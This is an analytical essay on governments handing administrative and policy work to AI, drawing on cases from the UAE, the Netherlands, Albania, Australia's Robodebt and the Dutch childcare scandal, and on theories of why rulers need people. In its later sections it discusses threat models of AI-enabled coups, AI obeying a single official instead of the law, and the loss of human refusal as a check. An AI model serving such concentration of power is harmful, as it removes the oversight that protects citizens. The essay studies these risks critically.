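# States that rely on AI in place of human institutions, and the concentration of power

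## What it means for a state to run on AI

A state runs on AI to the extent that AI systems do the work of governing that officials, soldiers and judges used to do. AI already does some of this work. At least one area of government uses it in 35 of 36 member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, a December 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, argues that governments already govern with AI, though AI will not fully govern anyone soon. An AI-reliant state, in which AI carries out a large share of administration, security or policy-making, would go much further. Such a state raises the question of what happens to political power when a government no longer needs many people to govern.

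### Politics, administration and the people who staff them

Political scientists divide government into politics and administration. Politics settles who makes decisions, how they get their posts and what the rules are, while administration carries out the rules. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) takes this division from an 1887 essay by future US president Woodrow Wilson and concedes that the boundary between the two is unclear.

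In a democracy, the political half is mainly elected. It consists of a legislature that makes the law and a government that directs the executive branch. The civil service, the permanent and mostly unelected staff of ministries and agencies, handles administration. The security forces (army, police, intelligence services) are the part of the executive that can use force. Courts interpret laws and settle disputes over them, including those between a citizen and the state.

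Much of citizens' contact with the state is with fairly junior employees. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) uses the established term "street-level bureaucrats" for the judges, police officers, teachers and social workers who apply public policy to particular people. They have discretion, meaning room to choose within the rules, because policies have vague and conflicting goals that someone has to fit to each case.

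Software makes the blurred line between politics and administration harder to ignore, because programmers must decide in advance what a clerk could have decided case by case. From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system, far simpler than present-day AI, that sorted unemployed people into three groups using 24 data points. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that the choice of data, which had looked like an administrative detail, belonged in an act of parliament, and that the government had breached the constitution by making that choice alone (AlgorithmWatch, *Poland*). *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces other discrepancies and backstage decisions from the same project.

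### Delegation, displacement, dependence and power concentration

Delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision while a human office keeps the authority and the ability to take it back. Schneier on Security gives the example of Kevin Newsom, a US circuit judge who in 2024 began asking AI for second opinions on the plain meaning of words in statutes. Newsom still decided the cases. The arrangement doesn't remove any clerks, and the court can stop using the tool at any time.

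Displacement means replacing the people who staffed an institution, which removes their judgement and their power to refuse. For example, a town might replace the clerks who issue residents' parking permits with software and make its decisions final. This goes beyond delegation, because no office can take back a decision. But the town does not depend on the software, since it could reopen a counter within weeks, and nobody has gained significant power.

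A state depends on AI when it could no longer carry out a function without it, at least not quickly or at a bearable cost. Ordinary software can create the same kind of dependence even when officials keep their jobs and still exercise their own judgement, as an accident in South Korea showed. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon knocked 647 systems offline, of which 436 served the public and 211 were internal networks, The Korea Times (2025) reported. Agencies switched to manual processing where they could, according to The Independent, and the interior ministry warned of delays.

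Power concentration means a small group gaining control over decisions that many people or separate institutions used to share. This can happen without machines. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how, after a rebellion in the eighth century, the emperors of Tang China began sending military orders through court eunuchs because the regular civil service was too slow. The eunuchs came to decide which reports reached the emperor first, and in time their office became more powerful than the chancellor's.

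One of these conditions can lead to another. An office that has delegated a task for years has little reason to replace staff who retire, and without experienced staff it cannot easily take the task back. But a government can stop at any stage, so it helps to distinguish the four terms.

### A ladder of delegation

Delegation also comes in degrees. For example, a benefits office could gradually hand more of the decision on a disability claim to AI.

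| Step | What the AI does | What the official can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Summarises the file and estimates whether the claimant qualifies | Read the file, decide, and write the decision |
| Drafting | Writes the decision letter and the reasons | Rewrite the draft or decline to sign it |
| Decision with review | Decides every claim | Block a decision before it takes effect |
| Decision subject to appeal | Decides, with immediate effect | Reverse the decision if the claimant objects |
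| Acting alone | Decides, pays, stops payment and recovers money, with no routine appeal | Switch off the whole system |
| Setting policy | Works out who should qualify and for how much | Choose the goal that the policy serves |

An official loses the power to refuse when a state moves from review to appeal. Under review, a person can block a decision before it takes effect. Under appeal, decisions take effect at once, and officials can only repair them afterwards, if the claimant appeals. An official who thinks a rule cruel never sees the people who were too ill or too discouraged to appeal. When the AI acts alone, officials cannot repair its decisions either. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) reaches a similar end point on its own scale, where the user's role goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. The observer can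 read the logs but can intervene only with an emergency off-switch. In a benefits office, that switch would stop everybody's payments, so an official could not use it to spare one family.

An office can choose how much autonomy to give its AI. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so even a very capable system can be required to ask before each action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses the same idea to define five levels of autonomy that an organisation may allow. In the middle of the scale, people supervise the AI's actions and can interrupt and reverse them. At the top, the AI acts within agreed policies without step-by-step supervision, and its actions are not routinely reversible.

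German legislation introduced fully automated administrative decisions at federal level in 2017, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) set out the conditions in *Germany*. The general rule permits such decisions only where a specific law provides for them and an official would have had neither discretion nor leeway in assessing the case. There are few practical examples under this rule, among them broadcasting-fee notices and vehicle registration. The tax and welfare codes are looser and allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. A tax return goes to an official if risk software flags it, a random check selects it or the taxpayer asks. Legal scholars like the looser wording because it can keep up with the technology, but it also allows the boundary of automation to move without a new vote in parliament.

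Removing officials' discretion can be beneficial. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) cites an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that automating street-level work can promote freedom and equality, because people no longer depend on the arbitrary will of individual officials. This argument is about applying fair rules fairly, so it is less useful when the rule itself is the problem.

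The highest level of AI use differs in kind from the others because it moves from administration into politics. The same 2024 paper distinguishes automating routine tasks from optimising policy, where an AI system runs large policy experiments and adjusts the policy in real time towards objectives that human policymakers still define. Policy can also change with less deliberation. The US tax agency uses software to open and process audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners. Bullock and colleagues explain that the software targets these claimants because their returns are simple enough for rule-based automation. Their high audit rates therefore result partly from what the software could handle.

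### Three hard cases

If an official approves every AI recommendation unread, the office is still at "decision with review" on paper, which the definitions above count as delegation. In practice, claims are decided as if there were no reviewer. Polish job-centre clerks came close to this. They could overrule the score, but early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. A low rate proves little by itself, since a good system would need few corrections. But AlgorithmWatch attributes it mostly to lack of time, and also to fear of what supervisors would do if someone later questioned a decision. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, so a high opinion of the system does not explain why clerks rarely overruled it.

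Niu argues that approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the record behind it, so the person who signs keeps formal authority while real governing capacity moves to whatever layer selects the evidence and writes the draft. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a related condition in which officials "keep signatures" while machine infrastructure determines which policies are feasible. Niu also offers some statistical support. Between 2016 and 2024, more capable and more digitised states had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. This pattern would fit failures going unseen inside smoothly run organisations, but it would equally fit capable states making fewer mistakes, and counts of public incidents cannot easily distinguish the two.

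Europe's highest court faced this problem in a December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. The bank formally made the loan decision, but a poor score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal, so the court treated the score itself as the decision (Verfassungsblog 2023). Applied to a benefits office, that reasoning would place an approval given without reading the case further up the ladder than the office's own rules do. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer relay the objection that it is easy to establish whether a human took part but hard to prove whether the human made any difference, so a test that requires claimants to prove the latter may protect them less. Under either test, the distribution of power still differs from displacement because an official who has stopped reading can start again, and could notice an order that was monstrous enough.

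An AI that replaces the clerks but not their superiors is harder to classify because it involves both delegation and displacement. The superiors have delegated work to a system whose rules they set and can change, while the clerks at the counter have been displaced. Max Weber's classic 1921 model of bureaucracy assumed a hierarchy of trained officials devoted to their posts, and here the lower part of that hierarchy is missing. Bullock and colleagues use the term "system-level bureaucracy" for organisations with centralised decisions, routine tasks and few or no street-level staff, and they think AI may speed the move towards them. It makes more sense to apply the definitions to each level than to the ministry as a whole. Power also becomes modestly more concentrated, since the few people who configure the software now make choices that thousands of clerks used to share.

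The last case is a ministry that keeps its whole staff but cannot work without the AI system. Something like this happened at the US Department of Defense in March 2026. The department declared Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits Anthropic wanted on surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out because military and national security platforms already used it widely, according to Fortune (2026). Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes far longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Air Force Times (2026) reported that recertifying systems could take months and that some users were putting off the switch.

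This is dependence without displacement, because no officer lost a post or the right to disobey an unlawful order. The dependence was also fairly mild, since the users relied on one company's product and a rival's was available, though one contractor thought it worse. Even so, the Pentagon complained of a vendor trying to "insert itself into the chain of command". A military that could not function without any AI would be in a much weaker position towards its suppliers.

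### What more capable AI would change

How far up the ladder a government can go depends partly on the technology. Agentic AI plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* describes a person setting the goal and the boundaries, and the system planning the steps and using other tools to carry them out. (The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term for several co-ordinated agents and calls a single one an AI agent.) By late 2026, AI agents working alone or in large teams often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

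Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Bullock and colleagues set the threshold at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. Earlier public administration research supported autonomous AI only for clear, repetitive and simple decisions. That reasoning would not hold for AGI, and Bullock and colleagues expect most governance tasks would then go by default to an "artificial bureaucrat", an AI agent able to fill an official's whole role. They are much less sure that such an agent would have a human official's loyalties or sense of responsibility.

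*Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice on global problems, contains versions of three claims about how a state's reliance on AI affects power. The first is that AI frees rulers from needing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and leaders of large projects have had to convince their workers that the work was at least acceptable. They would not have to convince an AI workforce. The second is that control falls to whoever commands the AI, for instance if a military trains its systems to obey one official instead of the law. The third is that states that rely on AI may come to dominate others, in the extreme case through what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to make complete world domination possible.

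The first claim could be true and the second false if a government stopped needing most of its clerks but still divided command of the AI among ministries, courts and parliament. 80,000 Hours itself lists forces that work against concentration, including commercial competition that keeps strong models widely distributed. Schneier on Security calls AI a "power-enhancing technology", equally useful for spreading power and concentrating it.

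## What governments have handed over to AI so far

By late 2026 several governments had promised to hand large parts of their work to AI. Most of the systems they use are at the lowest levels of delegation, where AI advises or drafts and an official decides.

| Country | What the government has announced | What runs now | Step on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Agentic AI in 50% of sectors, services and operations within two years | Four agents that assist officials | Advice and drafting, by the government's own description |
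| Netherlands | About 25,000 fewer civil service jobs by 2035 | Nothing yet under this plan | None yet |
| France | An AI assistant for all public employees | The assistant, which writes and summarises | Advice and drafting |
| United States | Faster adoption across federal agencies | Chatbots, and tools that flag contracts or possible military targets | Mostly advice and drafting |
| Albania | Public tenders run wholly by AI | A chatbot that helps citizens use online services | Below the ladder, since it decides no cases |

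### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has set the most ambitious target. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the stated purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making", which would put those operations near the top of the ladder. During the two years the government will assess ministers and heads of agencies on how well and how fast they adopt the system.

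In May the cabinet approved the first services for conversion and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits. According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, each ministry also had to form a team, headed by its minister, to carry out the change and set targets and indicators. Ministers under pressure to move quickly will therefore help decide how to measure their own progress. Neither the April nor the May announcement contains a rule for when an operation counts as converted, so a licensing office where AI summarises applications and one where AI grants the licences might both count towards the 50%.

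The government launched its first four agents at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and officials on 20 May. Government of Dubai's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat* (2026) describes all four as help for existing staff or processes. One supports procurement teams, one helps to verify data and review taxes, and one gives customer service staff quicker access to information. The fourth, for technical support, comes closest to acting alone because it manages IT services as well as assisting technicians, but it does not decide what any citizen owes or receives. A press release is weak evidence about who can block a decision, and tax auditors could in practice approve the agent's findings without reading them. But the government had good reason to advertise autonomy at this event, and it described no decision about a citizen or company that AI makes without an official.

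The state oil company, ADNOC, seems to be further along than the ministries. Its chief executive, who is also the industry minister, told the retreat that the company used more than 115 AI agents in functions such as personnel, finance and auditing, and that employees had built 3,000 models for their daily tasks. These are back-office uses, though, and have little to do with how the state treats its citizens.

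Since then the programme has mostly been preparation. In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop to launch its "strategic track", according to Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). In late November the cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform that gives government bodies access to AI models and tools. Gokulan (2026) reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that 17 companies and other partners have joined it. They include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud, according to Faisal (2026) in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*. Ata (2026) reports in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* that nine technology companies will also support the training programme.

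The strategy aims to halve the time government operations take, improve the quality and accuracy of their output by 90%, and keep at least 90% of the AI systems on secure government infrastructure. None of the targets Gokulan lists covers the share of decisions that AI makes alone. Citizens will get "mira", an AI assistant for government services, in March 2027.

So far the UAE is delegating work to AI, and it has announced training for its staff, while other governments have announced cuts. That could change if the trained employees end up with little to do. The April announcement lists lower operating costs among the project's goals.

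### Job cuts in the Netherlands and a French refusal

The Dutch government decided how many jobs to cut before publishing a plan for how AI would do the work. On 26 October 2026 Eric van der Burg, the junior minister responsible, announced that it would cut about 25,000 civil service jobs, saving €3.5 billion a year from 2035. The cabinet will present its AI plans early in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026). *Dutch government jobs* (Stan, 2026) also gives 2027 as the date for the AI plan.

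AI is only one of the tools for cutting the civil service. Darroch (2026), in *Van der Burg plans to use more AI*, puts the cut at 16% of civil servants and reports that the minister also wants to standardise IT systems and reduce the number of advisory bodies. The government has also linked the cuts to a drive to abolish 500 rules a year. If an office closes because parliament has repealed the rule it enforced, its decisions have not been handed over to AI.

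The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026) reports that the planned cut to Dutch government staff is roughly 15%, and that headcount grew by 41% between 2018 and 2025. If both percentages refer to the same staff, the Netherlands would still have about a fifth more civil servants after the cuts than it had in 2018. That makes the plan look less like an attempt to run the state without people. The cuts would be uneven, however. Police and defence are exempt, while ministries, inspectorates and the agencies that carry out policy could lose up to 60% of their staff. Inspectorates check whether others obey the law, so a deep cut there would affect the distribution of power more than the same cut in a payroll office.

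It is also doubtful that the cuts will happen in full. Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, told reporters that the government had hired more staff after earlier cuts. By contrast, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, estimated in 2024 that AI could partly automate over 40% of public sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. Critics objected that the institute had used AI to produce the estimate.

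In June 2026 the French government announced that all public sector workers would get a conversational AI assistant. In a ten-month trial, the assistant had cut the time spent on writing by about 12% and on summarising documents by 16%. Writing and summarising are only part of most officials' jobs, so savings of this size would fall far short of replacing 15% of them. The Straits Times also reports that the government will not accept AI that replaces civil servants or dehumanises relations between citizens and the administration.

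A promise to keep officials in their posts doesn't guarantee that they will keep using their own judgement, since they could still come to sign whatever the AI assistant drafts. But it keeps people in place who could refuse, and a later government would have to break the promise openly to remove them.

### The United States

The US government has lost far more staff than the Dutch plan would remove. A comparable US cut would eliminate about 150,000 federal jobs, according to a Bloomberg calculation in The Straits Times, around half the number of federal employees who left in 2025. The departures followed a campaign by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in the first months of President Trump's second term. In January 2025, within days of taking office, the administration emailed staff an offer to resign with several months' pay. Agencies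 had no AI ready to take over the work of everyone who accepted, so AI cannot be the reason for most of the departures.

AI did influence some of the cuts. In 2025 a DOGE programmer at the Department of Veterans Affairs used an AI model to flag contracts the department could cancel. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, found that the tool read only the opening pages of each contract and valued some small contracts at $34 million. The department said its staff reviewed the list before cancelling anything. If so, the tool only gave advice. But reviewers working to a political deadline may have little time to disagree with it.

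In April 2025 the White House budget office told civilian agencies to adopt AI faster. The same instructions require human oversight and a way for people to appeal when agencies use AI for "high-impact" purposes, such as decisions on benefits. However, the agencies that want to use AI can waive these requirements themselves.

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened an AI platform called GenAI.mil to its roughly three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors, mainly for office work such as research and drafting. The Pentagon also uses software called Maven to pick out possible targets in images and other sensor data, and officers decide whether to strike.

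### Albania's AI minister

Albania has given AI a higher title than any other state has, but almost no power. The system, Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a cabinet minister that would make public tenders "100% incorruptible".

The president's decree approving the new cabinet did not list Diella as a member. It made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Diella could not legally have been a minister anyway, because the Albanian constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. The decree gave Rama authority over the system that he had promised would take human influence out of procurement.

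Diella has not been shown to decide anything since. In February 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) found that it was still a chatbot working within set limits. Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, which relays a New York Times report, describes Diella helping people apply for government services online. That may well reduce petty bribery, since applicants no longer have to go through an official to get a document. The same article mentions a German think tank's finding that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. That finding is hard to reconcile with IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which in August 2026 still described evaluating tenders as a future role for Diella.

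Albanian prosecutors accuse senior officials of the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group. The agency's director and deputy director face charges, though as of August nobody had been indicted, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. IntelliNews reports that the government promises auditable decisions but has not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. Even a fair system could do little against corruption if the people who maintain it could change its criteria or the bids it receives.

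On 10 November 2026 Rama said in Paris that Albania aimed to have AI conduct all public procurement, according to 24 Orë's *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje, Rama nga Parisi* (2026). A week later he announced that a second assistant, "Gjoni", would soon join Diella in a new procurement system, as 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports. If the two assistants start choosing who wins contracts, Albania will move several steps up the ladder at once.

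### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two older systems did much more harm than anything in the table, with much simpler technology. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Officials had previously compared tax records with what claimants had reported and investigated some of the mismatches by hand. The scheme automated the comparison and the calculation of the debt, and removed most of the checking.

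Any caseworker could have spotted the error in the calculation. Welfare entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures, so the software divided the year's income by 26. A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Their income for the year would be A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight they were out of work, and demand repayment of benefits they had been entitled to. Claimants had to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were years old. They could appeal, but many paid because they could not find the evidence or did not know that they could object.

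A federal judge found in 2021 that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A later royal commission heard evidence from mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

Lawyers in the social services department warned as early as 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, took her objections to the head of her department in 2017. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that a debt based on averaging had no legal basis. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher body, but the department did not appeal and continued to pursue everyone else's debts.

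People outside the department forced the scheme to end. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought a case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized to cover a debt. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone, and it conceded the case days later. It promised refunds in 2020, while a class action was pending. A tribunal member's refusal had helped one claimant, but a court case was needed to challenge the rule the software applied to everyone.

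In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials stayed much more involved. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. This counts as advice on the ladder, because officials then examined the high-scoring applications themselves, although they did not know why the scores were high.

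The worst damage came from an all-or-nothing rule applied by human officials, who often reclaimed a whole year's benefit if parents had made a small mistake or failed to pay part of their own contribution. The sum could come to tens of thousands of euros. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, many from immigrant families, and some lost their homes or jobs. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld the rule for years. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, warned in a 2017 memo that the authority had treated parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it.

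Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for affected parents, kept bringing cases. Two members of parliament from different parties, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pressed ministers for documents, and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws published what they found. The court abandoned its strict reading in October 2019, and the government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry.

This case suggests that keeping people in an institution does not by itself prevent abuse. Thousands of officials and several judges could have refused to apply the rule, but most applied it. Still, the people who ended both schemes were able to because they had posts or rights that the responsible department could not take away. Replacing only the caseworkers with an AI system would have left those people in place, but if the system had also handled legal advice and appeals, it would have removed some of them.

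### Slow adoption and a flood of requests

There is good evidence that most governments are adopting AI slowly. A September 2025 OECD report, quoted in The Straits Times, found that government use of AI "trails the private sector" and that projects often remain pilots. The OECD also found that almost every member government uses AI somewhere, but a single chatbot is enough to count. In Britain, for example, the environment department's guidance still referred to Google Bard as of October 2026, almost three years after Google retired the brand. In February 2025, nearly one in ten English health trusts had no electronic patient records, which an AI system would need to do much with a patient's history.

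Slow adoption gives legislatures time to write rules, but they may not use it. Members of an OECD working group of government officials wrote in September 2026 that agentic AI was developing faster than the arrangements for governing it.

AI is also giving officials more work. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use "agentic flooding" to mean surges in the number or complexity of requests that strain a public service because AI has made them easy to submit. They started with 2,288 candidate services across 12 countries and kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, demand had changed accordingly, and an official or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. This left 84 possible cases in 11 countries.

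In most of the 84 cases, people used chatbots to write legal-sounding text and then submitted it by hand. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attributed a 55% rise in court cases in 2025 to AI-written claims, and some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases. That is better evidence than a rise in numbers alone, but overstretched agencies may have reasons to blame AI, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT appeared. Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to have measured how much AI contributed.

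Flooding makes it harder to cut staff, which is one of Blom's reasons for doubting the Dutch target. It also gives governments a reason to give AI more work, because a court that receives thousands of AI-written claims will want AI to read them. So far, governments have responded with AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases, and nearly all of these tools handled only one part of the process, such as detecting fake medical certificates in Brazil.

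The quickest response is to make requests harder to submit. Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work but warn that they most disadvantage poorer people and those with weak digital skills. Restrictions like these would be especially harmful where an appeal is the only safeguard. Even an A$100 fee would have discouraged many people with Robodebt notices from objecting.

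### Staff numbers and the power to refuse

The share of decisions that someone with authority sees before they take effect, together with how often that person rejects them, would be a better measure of displacement than headcount. The US government lost around 300,000 employees in a year, but AI did not take over most of their work. Robodebt removed human judgement from hundreds of thousands of cases while the welfare agency still employed thousands of people. Poland published something close to the better measure for its job centres, but the UAE's published targets contain nothing like it. The Dutch AI plan, due in 2027, could include such a figure.

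The known failures are also a biased sample. Australians and the Dutch learned what their governments had done because lawyers could sue, members of parliament could demand documents and newspapers could publish them. A similar system in a state without independent courts or a free press might run for decades without becoming a scandal, so we cannot infer from these two cases how often people manage to stop a bad system.

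None of these governments has tried to replace the people a ruler most needs in a crisis. The Dutch plan exempts the police and the armed forces, and American officers still decide whether to strike the targets that software finds. No government has yet tested whether it could do without the cooperation of its police and military.

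## Why rulers have needed people to govern

Soldiers and police officers matter most in a crisis, but governments depend on other people every day. Officials run the state, workers produce what it consumes and taxpayers pay for it. One argument about AI and political power holds that this dependence has protected ordinary people, and that AI could end it. The argument has five steps:

1. Rulers need soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers.
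2. This need gives those people bargaining power and the chance to refuse.
3. Their bargaining and refusals have helped to secure rights and restrain rulers.
4. AI could do these people's work, so that rulers no longer need them.
5. The restraint on rulers would then weaken.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways in which a state stays responsive to its citizens. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate means such as voting, and implicit alignment comes from the state's need for citizens' work, taxes and compliance. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit kind may matter more, and that people overlook it because no state has existed without it. The lack of such a state also makes the argument hard to test, so the best available evidence comes from comparing states that needed their people to different degrees.

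### Whom a ruler has to keep happy

The sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared the building of European states to a protection racket. He listed four uses of force by states: fighting rivals abroad, eliminating rivals at home, protecting their supporters, and extracting the means to do the other three. War was the most expensive, and rulers had to get the men, weapons, food and money for it from the population. Collecting these required tax offices, police forces and courts. During the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income.

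Rulers need some people much more than others. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, divide a country into four groups, each inside the last: all residents, the "selectorate" who have a real say in choosing the leader, the winning coalition whose support the leader must keep, and the leader. Leaders can reward their coalition with private goods, such as cash or contracts, which only members receive, or with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone. What remains is the leader's to spend:

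R + N·r·f(g) − p·g − W·z

R is income that doesn't depend on citizens' work, such as oil revenue. The next term is tax revenue, which is the number of taxpayers (N) times the tax rate (r) times what each taxpayer produces, f(g), which rises with the amount of public goods (g). The leader then buys the public goods at price p and gives each of the W coalition members a private reward z.

Suppose a ruler collects $100 million a year, provides no public goods and pays each essential supporter $60,000. With 1,000 supporters, the ruler spends $60 million and keeps $40 million. With 10 supporters, the ruler spends $600,000 and keeps $99.4 million. Even if each of the ten demanded $1 million, the ruler would keep $90 million.

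The size of the coalition also affects how the ruler treats everybody else. Suppose a water system costs $60 million a year, and each supporter values it as much as $60,000 in cash. A ruler with 1,000 supporters can satisfy them with the water system for the same price as cash, and the rest of the country gets clean water too. For a ruler with 10 supporters, the water system costs a hundred times as much as paying them in cash.

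Leopold II needed the support of far more people to rule Belgium than to rule the Congo. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch who had to work with a parliament. In the Congo, which he ruled as a private possession in the late nineteenth century, he needed only a small group of henchmen and a colonial army, the Force Publique, and they plundered the territory with great brutality.

AI could shrink a winning coalition. If machines did the policing, a ruler would need to keep only the people who ran them content, rather than thousands of police officers. But those few people might demand far more for their loyalty. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, supporters stay loyal partly because a defector cannot count on a place in the next leader's coalition. The defector's long-term chance of a place is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If a ruler can choose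 10 supporters from 100,000 candidates, that chance is 0.01%. If only 15 people in the country can run the system, it is 67%, so supporters risk much less by defecting.

### The power to withhold cooperation

Most governments could not afford to force everyone to obey all the time. Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, calls compliance "quasi-voluntary" when the law requires it but people comply out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. Levi uses "contingent consent" for people's agreement to do something the government requests but does not require, such as enlisting in the army. Both depend on whether people think the government keeps its promises, acts fairly and makes sure others do their share.

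French-speaking Canadians withheld this consent in both world wars, while English speakers volunteered in high numbers. French speakers thought the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education, and they feared, with reason, that officers would give orders only in English. They also believed that the constitution allowed conscription only if Canada was invaded. Their resistance made conscription harder to carry out, but Canada still conscripted men in both wars.

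In this account, whoever has something the government needs has bargaining power, and they may be a minority. *A predatory democracy?*, an essay on taxation in classical Athens, applies Levi's earlier work to a state whose politicians answered to a poor majority. There, the rich had the bargaining power as taxpayers.

Levi expects that people will comply only under coercion if they consider a government both untrustworthy and illegitimate, so rulers have a practical reason to earn trust. In African survey data, Levi and two co-authors found suggestive evidence of a "virtuous circle" in which trustworthy government leads to more compliance, which pays for better services. But the surveys recorded whether people said they were willing to pay taxes, not whether they paid. If the theory is right, AI could weaken citizens' position even without replacing them as taxpayers, because a government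 that could cheaply detect every unpaid tax bill would have less reason to care whether people paid willingly.

Officials have a different kind of power. Lipsky argues in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that the decisions and routines of teachers, police officers and welfare workers effectively become the policies they are supposed to carry out. If the police in one district stop arresting people for a minor offence, the law there has changed in practice, whatever parliament intended. Lipsky's work is good evidence that junior staff can frustrate their superiors, but weaker evidence that they protect the public. He found that they mostly used their discretion to cope with too many cases and too little money, and that at worst they gave in to favouritism and stereotyping.

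### How likely is it that somebody refuses?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, says people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. The strength of that check depends partly on how many people it takes to carry out an order.

Suppose an unlawful order needs 500 people to carry it out, and each has a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The probability that all of them obey is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If AI reduces the number of people needed to 5, the probability rises to 0.99^5, or about 95%. Each person is as likely to refuse as before, but fewer people have the chance to.

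But a single refusal may not stop an order. On average 5 of the 500 would refuse, and the other 495 could probably carry out most orders without them. A refusal matters more if the person who refuses holds a post that nobody else can fill, warns the victims, tells a court or a newspaper, or persuades others to refuse.

The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because people watch one another. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, describes the argument of Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers in a coup want above all to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they already have the army's support, or they call the senior officers together and declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup. When nobody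 objects, each officer concludes that the others support it. A minority of an army can therefore overthrow a government that most of the army would rather keep.

Suppose all 500 people do whatever one respected officer does, and that officer refuses 1% of the time. Each person still refuses 1% of the time, but the probability that everyone obeys is 99%, compared with 0.7% if they decided independently. In a crisis, the number of people involved may therefore protect the public much less than the calculation for independent decisions suggests, although the order fails completely if the officer refuses.

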